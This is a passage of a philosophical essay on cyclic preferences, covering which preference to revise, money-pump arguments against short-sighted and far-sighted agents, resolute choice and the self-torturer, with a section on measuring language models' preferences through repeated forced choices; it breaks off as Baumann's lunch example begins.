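# Cyclic preferences: why they are thought irrational, which preference to revise, and what this means for learned agents

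## Preference cycles and the choice of what to revise

An agent has cyclic preferences when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Philosophers and economists have mostly regarded this as a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a strong tradition, especially in economics, that requires a rational agent's preferences to form an order without cycles. The New Palgrave (1987), a dictionary of economics, traces the study of cycles at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote can produce a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

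An agent that finds a cycle among its own preferences and wants to remove it has to decide which preference to give up. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) describes his discomfort at finding that three of his own preferences formed a cycle, and compares it to learning that some of his beliefs contradict each other. He found it "not at all difficult to reverse one of them", and when he looked at the three side by side, he concluded that at least one was no longer a preference at all. He does not say which one, or how he could tell. In *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, the economists Rubinstein and Segal (2012) write that a chooser with a cycle who faces all three options is "frozen", because for each option there is a better one. They think this will probably lead him to change his preferences, but they do not say how.

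### What a cycle is

An agent strictly prefers one option to another when it ranks the first higher and would choose it if only those two were on offer. Nobody can strictly prefer A to B and B to A at the same time. An agent is indifferent between two options when it ranks them equally. Savage suggests a rough test for indifference, which is whether adding a very small bonus to either option would make the person choose that option.

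Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, the agent either strictly prefers one or is indifferent. Many real preferences are incomplete. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. This person prefers neither but is not indifferent, since a slightly worse apple would leave them just as undecided. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap.

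Transitivity is the condition that an agent who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Acyclicity is weaker and requires only that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start. An agent who prefers A to B and B to C, but has no view on how A compares with C, violates transitivity without having a cycle.

A concrete case helps. Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, retells one from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who imagines looking for a flat and caring about size, view and commute. With the letters rearranged to fit the pattern above, the flats are:

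- A, the lake flat: 70 square metres, a view of skyline, lake and woods, and a 60-minute commute.
- B, the garden flat: 40 square metres, a view of a garden, and a 5-minute commute.
- C, the wall flat: 100 square metres, a view of the neighbours' brick wall, and a 30-minute commute.

She prefers A to B for its size and view, B to C for its view and commute, and C to A for its size and commute. Each preferred option is better on two of the three criteria, and no single comparison looks foolish on its own.

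She always knows which flat to choose when only two are available, but when all three are, none of them is best. A best option is at least as good as every other, and here C beats A, A beats B, and B beats C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a weaker rule, which allows the agent to choose any option to which she prefers nothing else on offer, but this rules out all three flats too.

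The encyclopedia records a fair objection that this isn't enough to make the cycle irrational, since indifference also fails to single out an option and nobody thinks indifference is irrational. But an indifferent agent can pick either option and have no complaint afterwards, whereas the flat-hunter will end up in a flat that she ranks below another she could have had. Other people may also be able to exploit her cycle through a series of trades, which is the more famous worry.

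### Three repairs, three different winners

Reversing any one of the three preferences restores an order. The difficulty is that the three reversals restore three different orders.

| Preference reversed | Resulting order | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | B, the garden flat |
| B over C | C, A, B | C, the wall flat |
| C over A | A, B, C | A, the lake flat |

In each case, the option that used to lose the reversed comparison now ranks first, and the option that used to win it ranks last. Choosing which preference to revise therefore also determines which flat to rent.

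The rule of changing as little as possible does not decide between these repairs, because each one changes exactly one preference and keeps two. Nothing else in the three rankings favours one repair either, since replacing A with B, B with C and C with A throughout gives the same cycle. Any argument for one repair over another therefore has to draw on something else, such as how strong each preference is, the reasons for it, or how the agent came to have it.

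In Thoma's case the reasons are known, but they don't settle which preference to revise. Ranking the flats by commute alone gives the order B, C, A, ranking by size alone gives C, A, B, and ranking by view alone gives A, B, C. These orders are the three possible repairs, so choosing one means letting a single consideration override the other two, although she began by caring about all three.

In other cycles, one reversal gives a more sensible order than the others. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker choosing between one, two and three lumps of sugar (A, B and C). The drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump, so prefers less sugar for the sake of health, ranking A over B and B over C. The drinker can taste a difference of two lumps and prefers the sweeter coffee, ranking C over A. Reversing C over A gives the order A, B, C, where less sugar is always better. The other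 two single reversals give stranger results. Reversing A over B, for instance, puts two lumps first, three second and one last, which fits neither health nor taste. The order that does fit the drinker's taste for sugar, C, B, A, takes two reversals. So the number of reversals is a poor guide to whether the repaired preferences make sense.

The symmetry is also special to three options. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and also prefers A to C and B to D. Reversing the preference for D over A removes every cycle. Reversing the preference for A over B does not, because the agent still prefers A to C, C to D and D to A.

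### Responses other than reversal

An agent could withdraw a preference without adopting the opposite one. Suppose the flat-hunter stops preferring the lake flat to the garden flat. This breaks the cycle, since she now ranks only garden above wall and wall above lake. Withdrawal picks the same winner as a reversal would, even though it looks more cautious, because the garden flat is now the only one to which she prefers no other. And if she wants her preferences to be transitive, she must also rank garden above lake, which is the reversal she was avoiding. To stay neutral about the winner, she would have to withdraw more. Withdrawing two preferences leaves two possible winners, and withdrawing all three leaves her with no ranking.

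Or she could redescribe the options, splitting one into two. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The traveller may think that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but fine when the alternative is Rome. Then "home" covers two outcomes, and the four outcomes can be ranked without a cycle, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

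If agents may split options however they like, no pattern of choices counts as a cycle. Gustafsson limits this by treating two outcomes as the same whenever a rational agent would have to be indifferent between them. The traveller may still split the options if cowardice is reasonable to care about. It is harder to see how splitting would help with the flats, because the garden flat has the same view and commute whichever flat is the alternative.

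Finally, an agent could keep the cycle and guard against loss by looking ahead before accepting a trade or by sticking to a plan. This is more attractive if one thinks that some cycles are reasonable, as Edward is willing to grant. In one of his cases, a princess must marry one of two princes and decides to take the one more likely to win a boxing match between them. Prince A has won all ten of his fights against B, B has won all ten against C, and C has won all ten against A. Given her odd criterion, the cycle follows from the boxing records, and reversing a preference would mean ignoring some of the evidence. She would still need some way to choose if all three princes were available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1972 proposal that disregards defeats that are part of a cycle. In a simple three-way cycle, this rule permits all three options, so the agent can choose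 one even though the rule doesn't rank them.

### Preferences read off repeated choices

So far the agent has been a person who knows her own preferences and can think about them. A learned agent is a system whose choices come from training, in which developers adjust it on large amounts of data, rather than from a written list of preferences. The main example is language models, which learn to produce text. To find out what such a system prefers, researchers usually give it forced choices, in which it must pick one of two named options, and repeat each question many times.

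Savage would have approved of inferring preferences from choices, since he wanted decisions between acts to settle what a person prefers and distrusted answers based on introspection. Others hold that preferences are states of mind, which machines may lack. Forced choices also pose a more practical problem because they don't allow the answer "neither". A system that is indifferent or has a preferential gap still produces an answer every time, and a single answer of this kind looks the same as a preference.

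Repetition helps with this. The choice probability of A over B is the share of repeated askings in which the system picks A rather than B. A common way to summarise such figures is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option X a single score s(X) and derives the probabilities from differences in score:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(X) − s(Y))))

If two options have equal scores, the model gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives it about 90%. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, so the model's output cannot contain a cycle, whatever data it is fitted to.

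Now take an invented system and ask it each of three questions 100 times:

- It picks A over B 90 times.
- It picks B over C 70 times.
- It picks C over A 55 times.

The majority preferences form a cycle, and the same three repairs are available as before. But we now have more information than the three rankings alone.

First, the Bradley–Terry model cannot closely fit these figures. Odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C multiply to 21 to 1, so the model predicts that the system will pick A over C about 95% of the time, but the system does so only 45% of the time.

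Asking about each pair only once would often have hidden the problem. If the answers are independent, a single round of the three questions produces a cycle 36% of the time. In the other 64% of rounds, the system appears to have a coherent ranking, though not always the same one.

The system may have several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time. Rubinstein and Segal analyse a procedure of this kind. If a chooser draws with equal chances from the orders A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. (These are the same three repaired orders, now in the role of Condorcet's voters.) Any consistent ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three choice probabilities from such a mixture must add up to between 1 and 2. The system's observed choice frequencies add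 up to 2.15. With 100 askings per question, the excess over 2 is about twice the standard error, which is decent but not conclusive evidence against a pure mixture.

The figure of 55 is also weak evidence that the system prefers C to A. A fair coin lands heads at least 55 times in 100 tosses about 18% of the time, so the system may have no preference between the two. That would remove the cycle but not the inconsistency, because a system that clearly favours A over B and B over C but chooses at random between A and C still violates transitivity.

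Dropping the preference for C over A, which has the lowest choice probability of the three, would put A first. This may be the right revision, but a choice probability measures only how regularly the system picks an option. The system could pick C only slightly more often than A and still have a better reason for that choice than for the other two. Formal rules for repairing preferences disagree about which preference to drop.

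## Money pumps against short-sighted and far-sighted agents

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that other people can make money out of an agent who has them. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, tell the story behind it, which they credit to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. A cynical department head offers a certain Mr S. three jobs:

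- A, a full professorship at $5,000.
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000.

Mr S. is choosing among a full professorship (A), an associate professorship (B) and an assistant professorship (C), and each step down in rank comes with $500 more in salary. He prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank outweighs $500, but he prefers C to A because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. He starts with C. The department head points out that he prefers B and offers it to him for a small fee, so Mr S. pays $25. He then pays another $25 to exchange B for A. The department head then realises that Mr S. would rather have C than A. The story ends before the department head names a third price, but if Mr S. pays it, he will be back in his original job and more than $50 poorer, and the department head can repeat the offers.

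The story of Mr S. is usually taken as the first money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent, acting on its own preferences, to pay for what it could have kept for free. The name came ten years later. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, thinks it unclear whether Davidson and colleagues meant the story this way. They tell it straight after a different complaint, that Mr S., like the flat-hunter, has no best option, which doesn't depend on any trades.

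### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a money pump that needs only one payment. The agent starts with A. An exploiter offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A−, which is A minus a small fee. The agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A− to B, so it accepts all three offers. It ends up with A−, although it could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

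A money pump counts against the agent's preferences only if several assumptions hold. One is that the agent will pay something to act on a preference. Otherwise it could avoid exploitation by never paying. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, and so would accept some payment, perhaps tiny, to get A. The payment need not be money, as long as it makes the result worse in some way the agent cares about. If even the smallest coin is too much, the exploiter can instead charge a small chance of losing one.

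The money pump also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same between offers, and that the options do too, as far as the agent is concerned. Suppose Mr S. changes his mind about A and C after his second payment. Then his preferences are not cyclic at any one time, and Davidson and colleagues would no longer call him irrational. If the full professorship is worth more to him on Monday than on Friday, they treat it as two options, which also removes the cycle.

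The argument also assumes that the agent is short-sighted, in that it judges each offer as if no others would follow.

Finally, the argument has to get from the loss to the conclusion that the preferences are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* divides this step into two principles. The first is that a rational agent does not knowingly pay for something it could have kept by walking away. The second is that if certain preferences would force an agent to break a rule of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. The second principle is meant to answer the objection that few of us will ever meet such a department head. Gustafsson thinks that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on whom it happens to meet.

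### Seeing the offers coming

The easiest assumption to attack is that the agent is short-sighted. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick's 1986 objection that someone who sees what is in store can refuse to trade and "need not act as if he wore blinders."

The loss reveals a fault in the agent's preferences only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because even perfectly rational people lose money to traders who know more than they do. The defender of the argument therefore cannot reply that the agent doesn't know what is coming.

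Such an agent can use backward induction, which means settling the last choice first, then the one before it, and so on to the present. Here is how it works with the three offers above:

- At the third offer, the agent would swap B for A−, because it prefers A−.
- At the second offer, accepting B would therefore lead to A−. The agent prefers C to A−, so it would refuse and keep C.
- At the first offer, accepting C would therefore mean keeping C. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts.

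The far-sighted agent trades once, pays nothing, and ends up with something it prefers to what it started with. Rabinowicz proves that far-sighted agents also escape pumps of this kind with more options or more rounds. They always stop before completing the cycle once.

The agent has to predict its own later choices, because making a plan is not enough. Suppose it considers every outcome it could reach, judges A, B and C acceptable, and plans to get B by trading twice. Once it has B, it can no longer get A for free. The third offer is a choice between B and A−, so the agent pays to trade B for A−.

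### An exploiter who repeats refused offers

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, but in 1997 he found one that works even against agents with foresight. The offers are the same, but there are always three rounds, and the exploiter repeats a refused offer in the next round.

What the agent ends up with now depends only on how many trades it makes. With no trades it keeps A, with one it gets C, with two it gets B, and with three it gets A−. The agent prefers each of these outcomes to the one before it, so in the last round it will accept whatever the exploiter offers. It knows this in the second round, so refusing then would only leave it one trade short, and it accepts. The same reasoning applies in the first round, where accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. The agent therefore makes all three trades and pays to get back the A it started with, even though it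 foresees the whole sequence.

The weak point is backward induction's assumption that the agent would go on choosing rationally, and would still expect to, even after making a mistake. The assumption matters because the agent, to decide about the first offer, has to predict what it would do after accepting and after refusing, and at least one of these moves is a mistake. But an agent that has just done something irrational has some reason to doubt its next choice too.

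*Money-Pump Arguments* describes how such doubts could block the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepts the first offer, it will foolishly refuse the other two and be left with C, but that if it refuses the first offer, it will choose well afterwards and end up with B. Since it prefers B to C, it should refuse. Accepting would therefore be irrational, and because the agent expects to choose foolishly only after accepting, it can still believe that a rational agent chooses rationally.

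Rabinowicz replies that in a short series an agent could regard its past slips as isolated mistakes. Even if it could, an argument that cyclic preferences are irrational for everyone shouldn't depend on how an agent explains its slips.

### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz devised a pump that avoids this problem. The agent again holds A and knows all the offers in advance, but accepting an offer ends the series and refusing leads to the next offer.

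| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First: pay a small fee to keep A | It has A− | The second offer follows |
| Second: swap A for B | It has B | The third offer follows |
| Third: swap A for C | It has C | It keeps A for free |

The agent could keep A for free by refusing three times. Solving the series backwards shows that it won't:

- At the third offer, the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A.
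- At the second offer, the choice is therefore between B now and C later. It prefers B to C, so it would take B.
- At the first offer, the choice is therefore between A− now and B later. It prefers A− to B, so it pays.

The agent knows that if it refuses to pay, it will later trade A for B. It would rather pay the fee and keep A than end up with B, so it pays to prevent that trade.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a series BI-terminating when, at every point, the move that backward induction recommends ends the series. This lets them defend the result with a much weaker assumption about trust, namely that the agent stays rational and keeps trusting itself as long as its choices have been rational.

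The proof is by contradiction. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. Then the agent is still rational and still trusts itself when the second offer comes. Suppose it is also rational to refuse the second offer. Then the agent would expect to choose rationally at the third offer and get C. But it prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is not rational, and it would take B instead. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, and the agent prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer is not rational either.

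In the new pump, accepting the first offer ends the series, so the agent knows exactly what it will get. This proof therefore doesn't depend on what the agent would do after an irrational choice. A similar proof fails for the pump with repeated offers, because accepting the first offer leaves two more choices. If accepting is irrational, the agent may then choose badly, and we can't say that it would end up with A−.

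Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that if an agent expects to take B unless it pays, paying is obviously rational given its preferences. This is their answer to the objection that paying could be irrational too, which would leave the agent with no rational move.

The pump also works on longer cycles, with one offer for the fee and one for each of the other options. It can also extract much more than a small fee. Suppose that, however much the agent has already lost, one extra cent is never enough to reverse any of the three preferences. Then some series of about a hundred million offers leads the agent to pay $1,000,000.02 at the first offer, again to keep what it could have kept for free. Few real preferences are likely to be that insensitive to money, but the argument doesn't depend on the loss being large.

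An agent might try to protect itself with a further rule, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed has discussed. It refuses, where it can, any offer that may leave it with something it would not have picked from the full list of possible results. It would not pay at the first offer, because it would never pick A− from a list that includes A. Gustafsson replies that the proof above applies to this agent too, and he also describes a pump that the rule does not stop.

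In that pump the agent holds a lottery ticket with equal chances of A, B and C, and the exploiter offers to let it keep the ticket for a small fee. If the agent refuses, the draw takes place, and the exploiter offers to swap whatever the agent has won for the option it prefers to its prize, at double the fee. The agent would accept, swapping A for C, B for A, or C for B. Refusing the first offer therefore gives it equal chances of the three options with a double fee, and accepting gives it the same chances with a single fee, so it pays the single fee. The rule does not prevent this, because the agent would not have picked either result from the full list.

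### Does the loss show irrationality?

Rabinowicz accepts that exploiters can money-pump far-sighted agents with cyclic preferences, but he doubts that this makes the preferences irrational. He argues that we should judge preferences by the reasons for them as well as by their consequences. If the agent has good reasons for each preference in the cycle, losing money to a determined exploiter may not be enough to show that the preferences are irrational.

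He supports this with a case about belief. Suppose you have good reason to expect that someone will brainwash you tomorrow into being too sceptical about some claim. A persistent bookmaker who knows this can sell you a bet on the claim today and buy it back tomorrow at a lower price. With a suitable side bet, the bookmaker makes a certain profit. Still, it would be silly to lower your confidence today just to protect yourself from the bookmaker.

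He also compares an agent over time to a married couple. Suppose the couple own A, the wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. Each can trade without the other's consent. An exploiter can charge a fee each time to swap A for C with the wife, C for B with the husband, and B for A with the wife. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has done anything irrational.

But the couple lose money because they disagree, while the agent in the pump has the same preferences at every offer. If it also knows what it chose before, it ought to be able to coordinate with itself. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes this point against a similar comparison with groups. Rabinowicz admits a similar weakness in the brainwashing case, since an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't expect its preferences to get worse.

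I think Gustafsson has the better of the comparison, but it leaves the question of grounds open.

 

The flat-hunter, for example, still has a reason for each of her preferences. Gustafsson answers a related objection, that paying at the first offer is sensible because the agent cannot make its later self refuse the other trades. He agrees that the payment is sensible given the preferences, but he blames the cycle because the agent's own cyclic preferences prevent it from having A without paying. Someone convinced by the reasons for each preference could instead blame the agent's failure to stick to a plan, which is the idea behind resolute choice.

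### Intransitive preferences without a strict cycle

The pump depends on all three strict preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. The invented system in the previous section is much like this if its choices between A and C are coin tosses. This agent might keep A at the third offer, so it has no clear reason to take B at the second, and the argument fails.

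*Money-Pump Arguments* offers two ways to turn such preferences into a strict cycle. One is to subtract from A a fee so small that the agent still prefers the result, A−, to B. Since the agent was indifferent between A and C, it should prefer C to A−. It then prefers A− to B, B to C, and C to A−, so the exploiter can use the same pump as before.

A critic could reject the step about tipping, which is a limited form of transitivity. For example, someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and one to Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1. Gustafsson replies that such indifference works like a preferential gap, for which he has a separate money pump.

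The other way uses gambles. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, and the agent can hold one of these gambles:

| | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

If the first event happens, the agent prefers what it gets from Gamble 1 to what it gets from Gamble 2. If either of the other events happens, it considers what it gets from Gamble 1 at least as good. So it should prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. By the same reasoning, it should prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 3, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1. These preferences form a strict cycle, even though the agent's preferences over A, B and C do not. But if the three events are equally likely, each gamble gives the same chances of A, B and C. An agent that cares only about those chances will be indifferent between the gambles, and could reject the event-by-event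 comparison instead of revising its preferences.

The pump for preferential gaps matters for agents who withdraw a preference without reversing it. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B that small fees do not close. It holds A, and the exploiter makes four offers, each of which ends the series if the agent accepts:

- Keep A for a small fee.
- Keep A for double the fee.
- Swap A for B.
- Swap A for B and pay a small fee.

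The agent might accept or refuse the last offer. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending with B minus a fee and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so a cautious agent would accept it and take B. The agent might accept or refuse the second offer, since it has no preference between B and A with the double fee. Refusing the first offer therefore risks the double fee and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A with the single fee, so it accepts the first offer and pays the single fee.

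This argument needs a rule of caution as well as backward induction. The rule is less convincing for an agent that is certain how it would break ties later. But if we accept the rule, an agent that drops one preference from a cycle avoids one pump and is still open to another.

### Endless offers and coherent agents

Some critics say that money-pump arguments prove too much, because an endless series of offers can exploit anyone. Suppose an agent prefers more money to less. It starts with A, and each offer it accepts adds a little money. It can stop at any time and keep its gains, but if it never stops, it must return them all and pay a fee. Every offer looks worth accepting, but an agent that accepts them all ends up with A−, which is A minus the fee.

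*Money-Pump Arguments* argues that foresight protects this agent. If rationality required the agent to accept every offer, then at the first offer it would expect to accept all the others and end up with A−. It would do better to refuse and keep A, so rationality cannot require it to accept them all. Gustafsson then adds a rule against risking a result worse than anything the alternative could lead to, and argues that under this rule accepting every offer is not even permissible.

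He is less sure what the agent should do instead. It could plan to stop after a thousand offers, but at that point it would prefer to take one more. He tentatively suggests that it walk away with A at the start, giving up money it could certainly have had. If coherent agents may do this, forgoing a sure gain cannot by itself be a sign of irrationality. The argument against cycles must therefore rest on the agent paying for something it could have kept, as it does in the pump with the fee at the first offer.

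### Every repair stops the pump

Suppose the agent accepts the argument and reverses one of its three preferences. The table shows what it would then do at each offer in the pump that charges the fee at the first offer.

| Preference reversed | New order | First offer (fee to keep A) | Second offer (B) | Third offer (C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | Refuse | Accept | Not reached | B |
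| B over C | C, A, B | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | C |
| C over A | A, B, C | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | A |

The pump needs each preference in the cycle once, so removing any of them stops it. In every case the agent pays nothing and ends up with its new first choice. The exploiter's starting point also gives no reason to revise one preference rather than another, since a similar pump works on an agent who holds B or C.

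The size of the loss doesn't help us decide which preference to revise either. An exploiter may be able to charge the agent more for acting on one preference than on another, but if the agent reverses any one of the three, it loses nothing.

Gustafsson aims to show that the structure of cyclic preferences is irrational, so it doesn't matter to his argument which preference the agent revises. He mentions evidence that people don't let others keep money-pumping them, and says that those who revise their preferences to avoid this have learned the argument's lesson. But they could have learned it just as well by revising a different preference.

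As with the lumps of sugar, some ways of revising cyclic preferences make more sense than others. For Mr S., the order A, B, C follows academic rank, while C, A, B fits neither rank nor salary. Both orders would protect him equally well from the department head.

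## Keeping a cycle and avoiding the loss

Reversing a preference stops the money pump, but so would any habit that keeps the agent from paying. Some philosophers think an agent could adopt such a habit and keep its cyclic preferences. Others think certain cycles are not irrational. If either group is right, the agent may not need to give up any of its preferences.

### Sticking to a plan

The best-known habit of this kind is resolute choice, which means keeping to an earlier plan even when present preferences favour leaving it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended it in 1990.

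In the pump with the fee at the first offer, followed by offers of B and C, a resolute agent might plan to refuse all three offers. When the third one comes it would rather have C, but it sticks to the plan and keeps A for free. It could also have planned to get B or C for free:

| Planned result | What the agent does | Preference it acts against |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses all three offers | C over A, at the third offer |
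| B | Refuses the first, accepts the second | A− over B, at the first offer |
| C | Refuses two, accepts the third | B over C, at the second offer |

Each plan overrides one preference, essentially the one the agent would have to reverse to make the planned result its first choice. So a resolute agent still has to decide which preference to override, but it decides for one series of offers at a time and can decide differently next time.

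The agent also needs a way to pick a plan. Rabinowicz points out that an agent with no best option has nothing to aim for, a problem that McClennen avoids by assuming that some option is always acceptable. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a rule that would help, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which forbids choosing a covered option. Option X covers option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and to everything that Y beats. A covers A−, because the agent prefers A to A− and to B, the only option that A− beats. The rule therefore forbids paying the fee, but it leaves the other three plans open because nothing covers A, B or C.

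Gustafsson asks how a resolute agent can refuse C at the third offer, and rejects all six answers he finds in the literature. The simplest is that the agent acts against its preference. He thinks this is irrational, because the preference should already reflect everything the agent cares about. A defender could say that the plan serves the agent well, since keeping A is better than paying for it. That was a good reason at the first offer, but by the third the alternative to A is C, which the agent prefers.

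If adopting the plan makes the agent rank A above C, then the agent avoids the loss only by changing its preferences, and the argument against them has succeeded. Gustafsson doubts that a plan could instead make the agent unable to accept C, since people can abandon their plans. He adds that making oneself unable to accept C would be an extra option at the start, and the pump could attach a cost to it high enough to deter the agent.

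In two more answers, the agent wants to be steadfast, either as a preference about its preferences or as part of what it wants from each outcome. The last choice is then between keeping A as planned and getting C by breaking the plan. Gustafsson replies that a past decision is no reason to act once the reasons for that decision are gone. In the mildest form of resoluteness, the agent sticks to a plan only when it doesn't prefer to leave it. This could protect an agent with preferential gaps, but not one with a strict cycle.

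Rabinowicz is more sympathetic. He denies that being resolute adds an option at the start, because a resolute agent still decides at each offer whether to go on with the plan. But he regards resoluteness as a kind of self-control, which people have in varying degrees, rather than a requirement of rationality. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) he proposed a compromise called wise choice, in which the agent considers only the plans that it expects to carry out.

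He thinks an agent can lack self-control and still be rational at every moment. Resoluteness may save the agent money, but it does little to show that the cycle was reasonable.

### Remembering past trades

The pumps also assume that past offers don't matter. Under this assumption, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls Decision-Tree Separability, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The agent may remember that it once held A, but this must not affect what it does now.

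Suppose the agent's past trades affect its choices. It keeps a record of them (for a language model, this could be the earlier text of the conversation) and refuses to pay for anything it has already traded away. In the simple pump with three swaps, it trades A for C and C for B, then refuses to pay to get A back. This rule does not stop the pump with the fee at the first offer, because the agent pays while it still holds A and has no earlier trade to remember.

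A stricter rule forbids the agent from choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. This does stop that pump. After refusing A−, the agent cannot take B, which it ranks below A−, and after refusing B, it cannot take C. It therefore keeps A without paying anything or looking ahead.

The stricter rule also has a problem, because it can leave the agent with no permitted choice when the exploiter repeats refused offers. The agent trades A for C and then refuses B, because it ranks B below A. When the exploiter offers B again, the rule forbids B for the same reason, but it now also forbids keeping C, because the agent has turned down B and ranks C below it. Every option in a cycle ranks below some other, so this happens to any agent that has turned down enough options.

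Gustafsson's objection is more general. Once the agent has given up the chance to keep A for free, that chance is a sunk cost, and he thinks it irrational to care about it for its own sake. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal approach to rationality, since it is a claim about what agents may reasonably care about. This weakens the argument a little, because it was meant to show a fault in the structure of cyclic preferences, but against an agent that cares about its trading record it also requires a premise about which concerns are reasonable.

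### The self-torturer

In *Choosing Well*, Andreou (2023) argues that rational agents can have disorderly preferences and that rationality can still guide them. Her main example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990).

The self-torturer wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may stay where he is or go up one setting and receive $10,000. He can briefly try out other settings before he decides, but once he goes up, he can never go back down.

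At setting 0 he prefers setting 1, because he will feel no different and will be $10,000 richer. At setting 1 he prefers setting 2 for the same reason, and so on. If he always follows his preference, he ends up at setting 1,000 with $10 million and in agony, and would gladly return the money to go back to 0. His preferences form a cycle over 1,001 options. In *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2015), Andreou notes that this is not a money pump, because he can't get back to where he started at any price.

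Looking ahead helps him, but it makes his choice depend on where the dial ends. Suppose he prefers the lower of two settings when they are at least 100 apart and the higher one when they are closer. Backward induction starts from the top setting, 1,000. From any setting between 901 and 999 he would go on to 1,000, but at 900 he would stop, since he prefers 900 to 1,000. From any setting between 801 and 899 he would go on to 900, so at 800 he would stop. The pattern repeats down to 0, so he never turns the device on. If the dial went up to 1,050, the same reasoning would make him stop at 50. It is hard to see why 50 extra settings at the painful end should change his decision.

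Andreou's solution relies on the fact that people judge outcomes as great, good, poor or terrible, besides preferring some to others. She calls these judgements categorial and thinks that rationality depends on them as well as on preferences. A series of choices should not leave the agent in a lower category than the agent could have reached. The self-torturer should therefore stop while his situation is still in the best category available, even though he will prefer the next setting when he does. Because the borders between categories are vague, no single step clearly takes him from good to merely acceptable, so Andreou applies the requirement to the whole series instead of to each choice.

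Andreou cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who argued in 2010 that someone who really has these preferences should go all the way to 1,000 rather than stop, because at any earlier setting he would do better by going one further. Andreou's approach fits the case better, since MacIntosh's advice leads to an outcome the man himself finds terrible.

For money pumps, Andreou adds the principle that it is irrational to end up with an option that is worse than another available option in one respect and otherwise the same. This principle does not depend on categories, and it rules out A−.

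In *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, Thoma (2024) agrees that it can be rational to act against a preference, but doubts that Andreou needs categories to show it. If we can assess the rationality of whole series of choices, the Uncovered-Choice Rule yields sensible guidance from preferences alone. It excludes A− in the money pump, and Thoma expects it to exclude the torturous settings too, as long as the man's preferences are sensible.

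The invented preferences above support her claim. Setting 0 covers setting 199 because he prefers 0 to 199 and to everything 199 beats, which is settings 100 to 198 and those from 299 up. Likewise, every setting above 199 is covered by the one 199 places below it. Nothing covers the settings from 0 to 198. Under the rule, he should therefore stop somewhere in that range, with at most $1,980,000, and adding settings at the top of the dial would not change this.

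Thoma also answers the charge that acting against a preference is always irrational. If an agent with cyclic preferences has to choose from A, B and C at once, it will prefer another available option to whichever one it takes. Anyone who thinks it may choose one of them has already accepted that it may act against a preference. Gustafsson could reply that this only shows what is wrong with the cycle. The dispute is then about whether an agent may keep preferences that it cannot always follow.

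Thoma herself does not think that people's preferences always settle what they should choose. People usually begin with attitudes to particular features, such as pain and money, and can make mistakes when they later form preferences between whole options. Someone who came to prefer A− to A would be wrong by their own standards, and should still choose A. Judgements such as "good" and "terrible" are also about whole options, so she thinks they can be mistaken in the same way.

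This gives an agent with a cycle a reason to check its preferences against its attitudes to the features of each option. Sometimes the check will reveal a mistake and show which preference to revise, but in Thoma's example of the three flats it doesn't.

### Two defences of cycles

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, goes further and argues that some cycles contain no mistake at all. His example is Fred, who is choosing lunch:

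- A, saltimbocca (a veal dish) for $6.
- B, a plate of spaghetti for $4.
- C, a slice of pizza for $2.

Fred prefers A to B and B to C, because the better meal costs only $2 more and he hardly notices $2. But he does notice $4, so he prefers C to A. Baumann gives figures for how much Fred gains or loses, in taste and in money, by choosing one meal instead of another:

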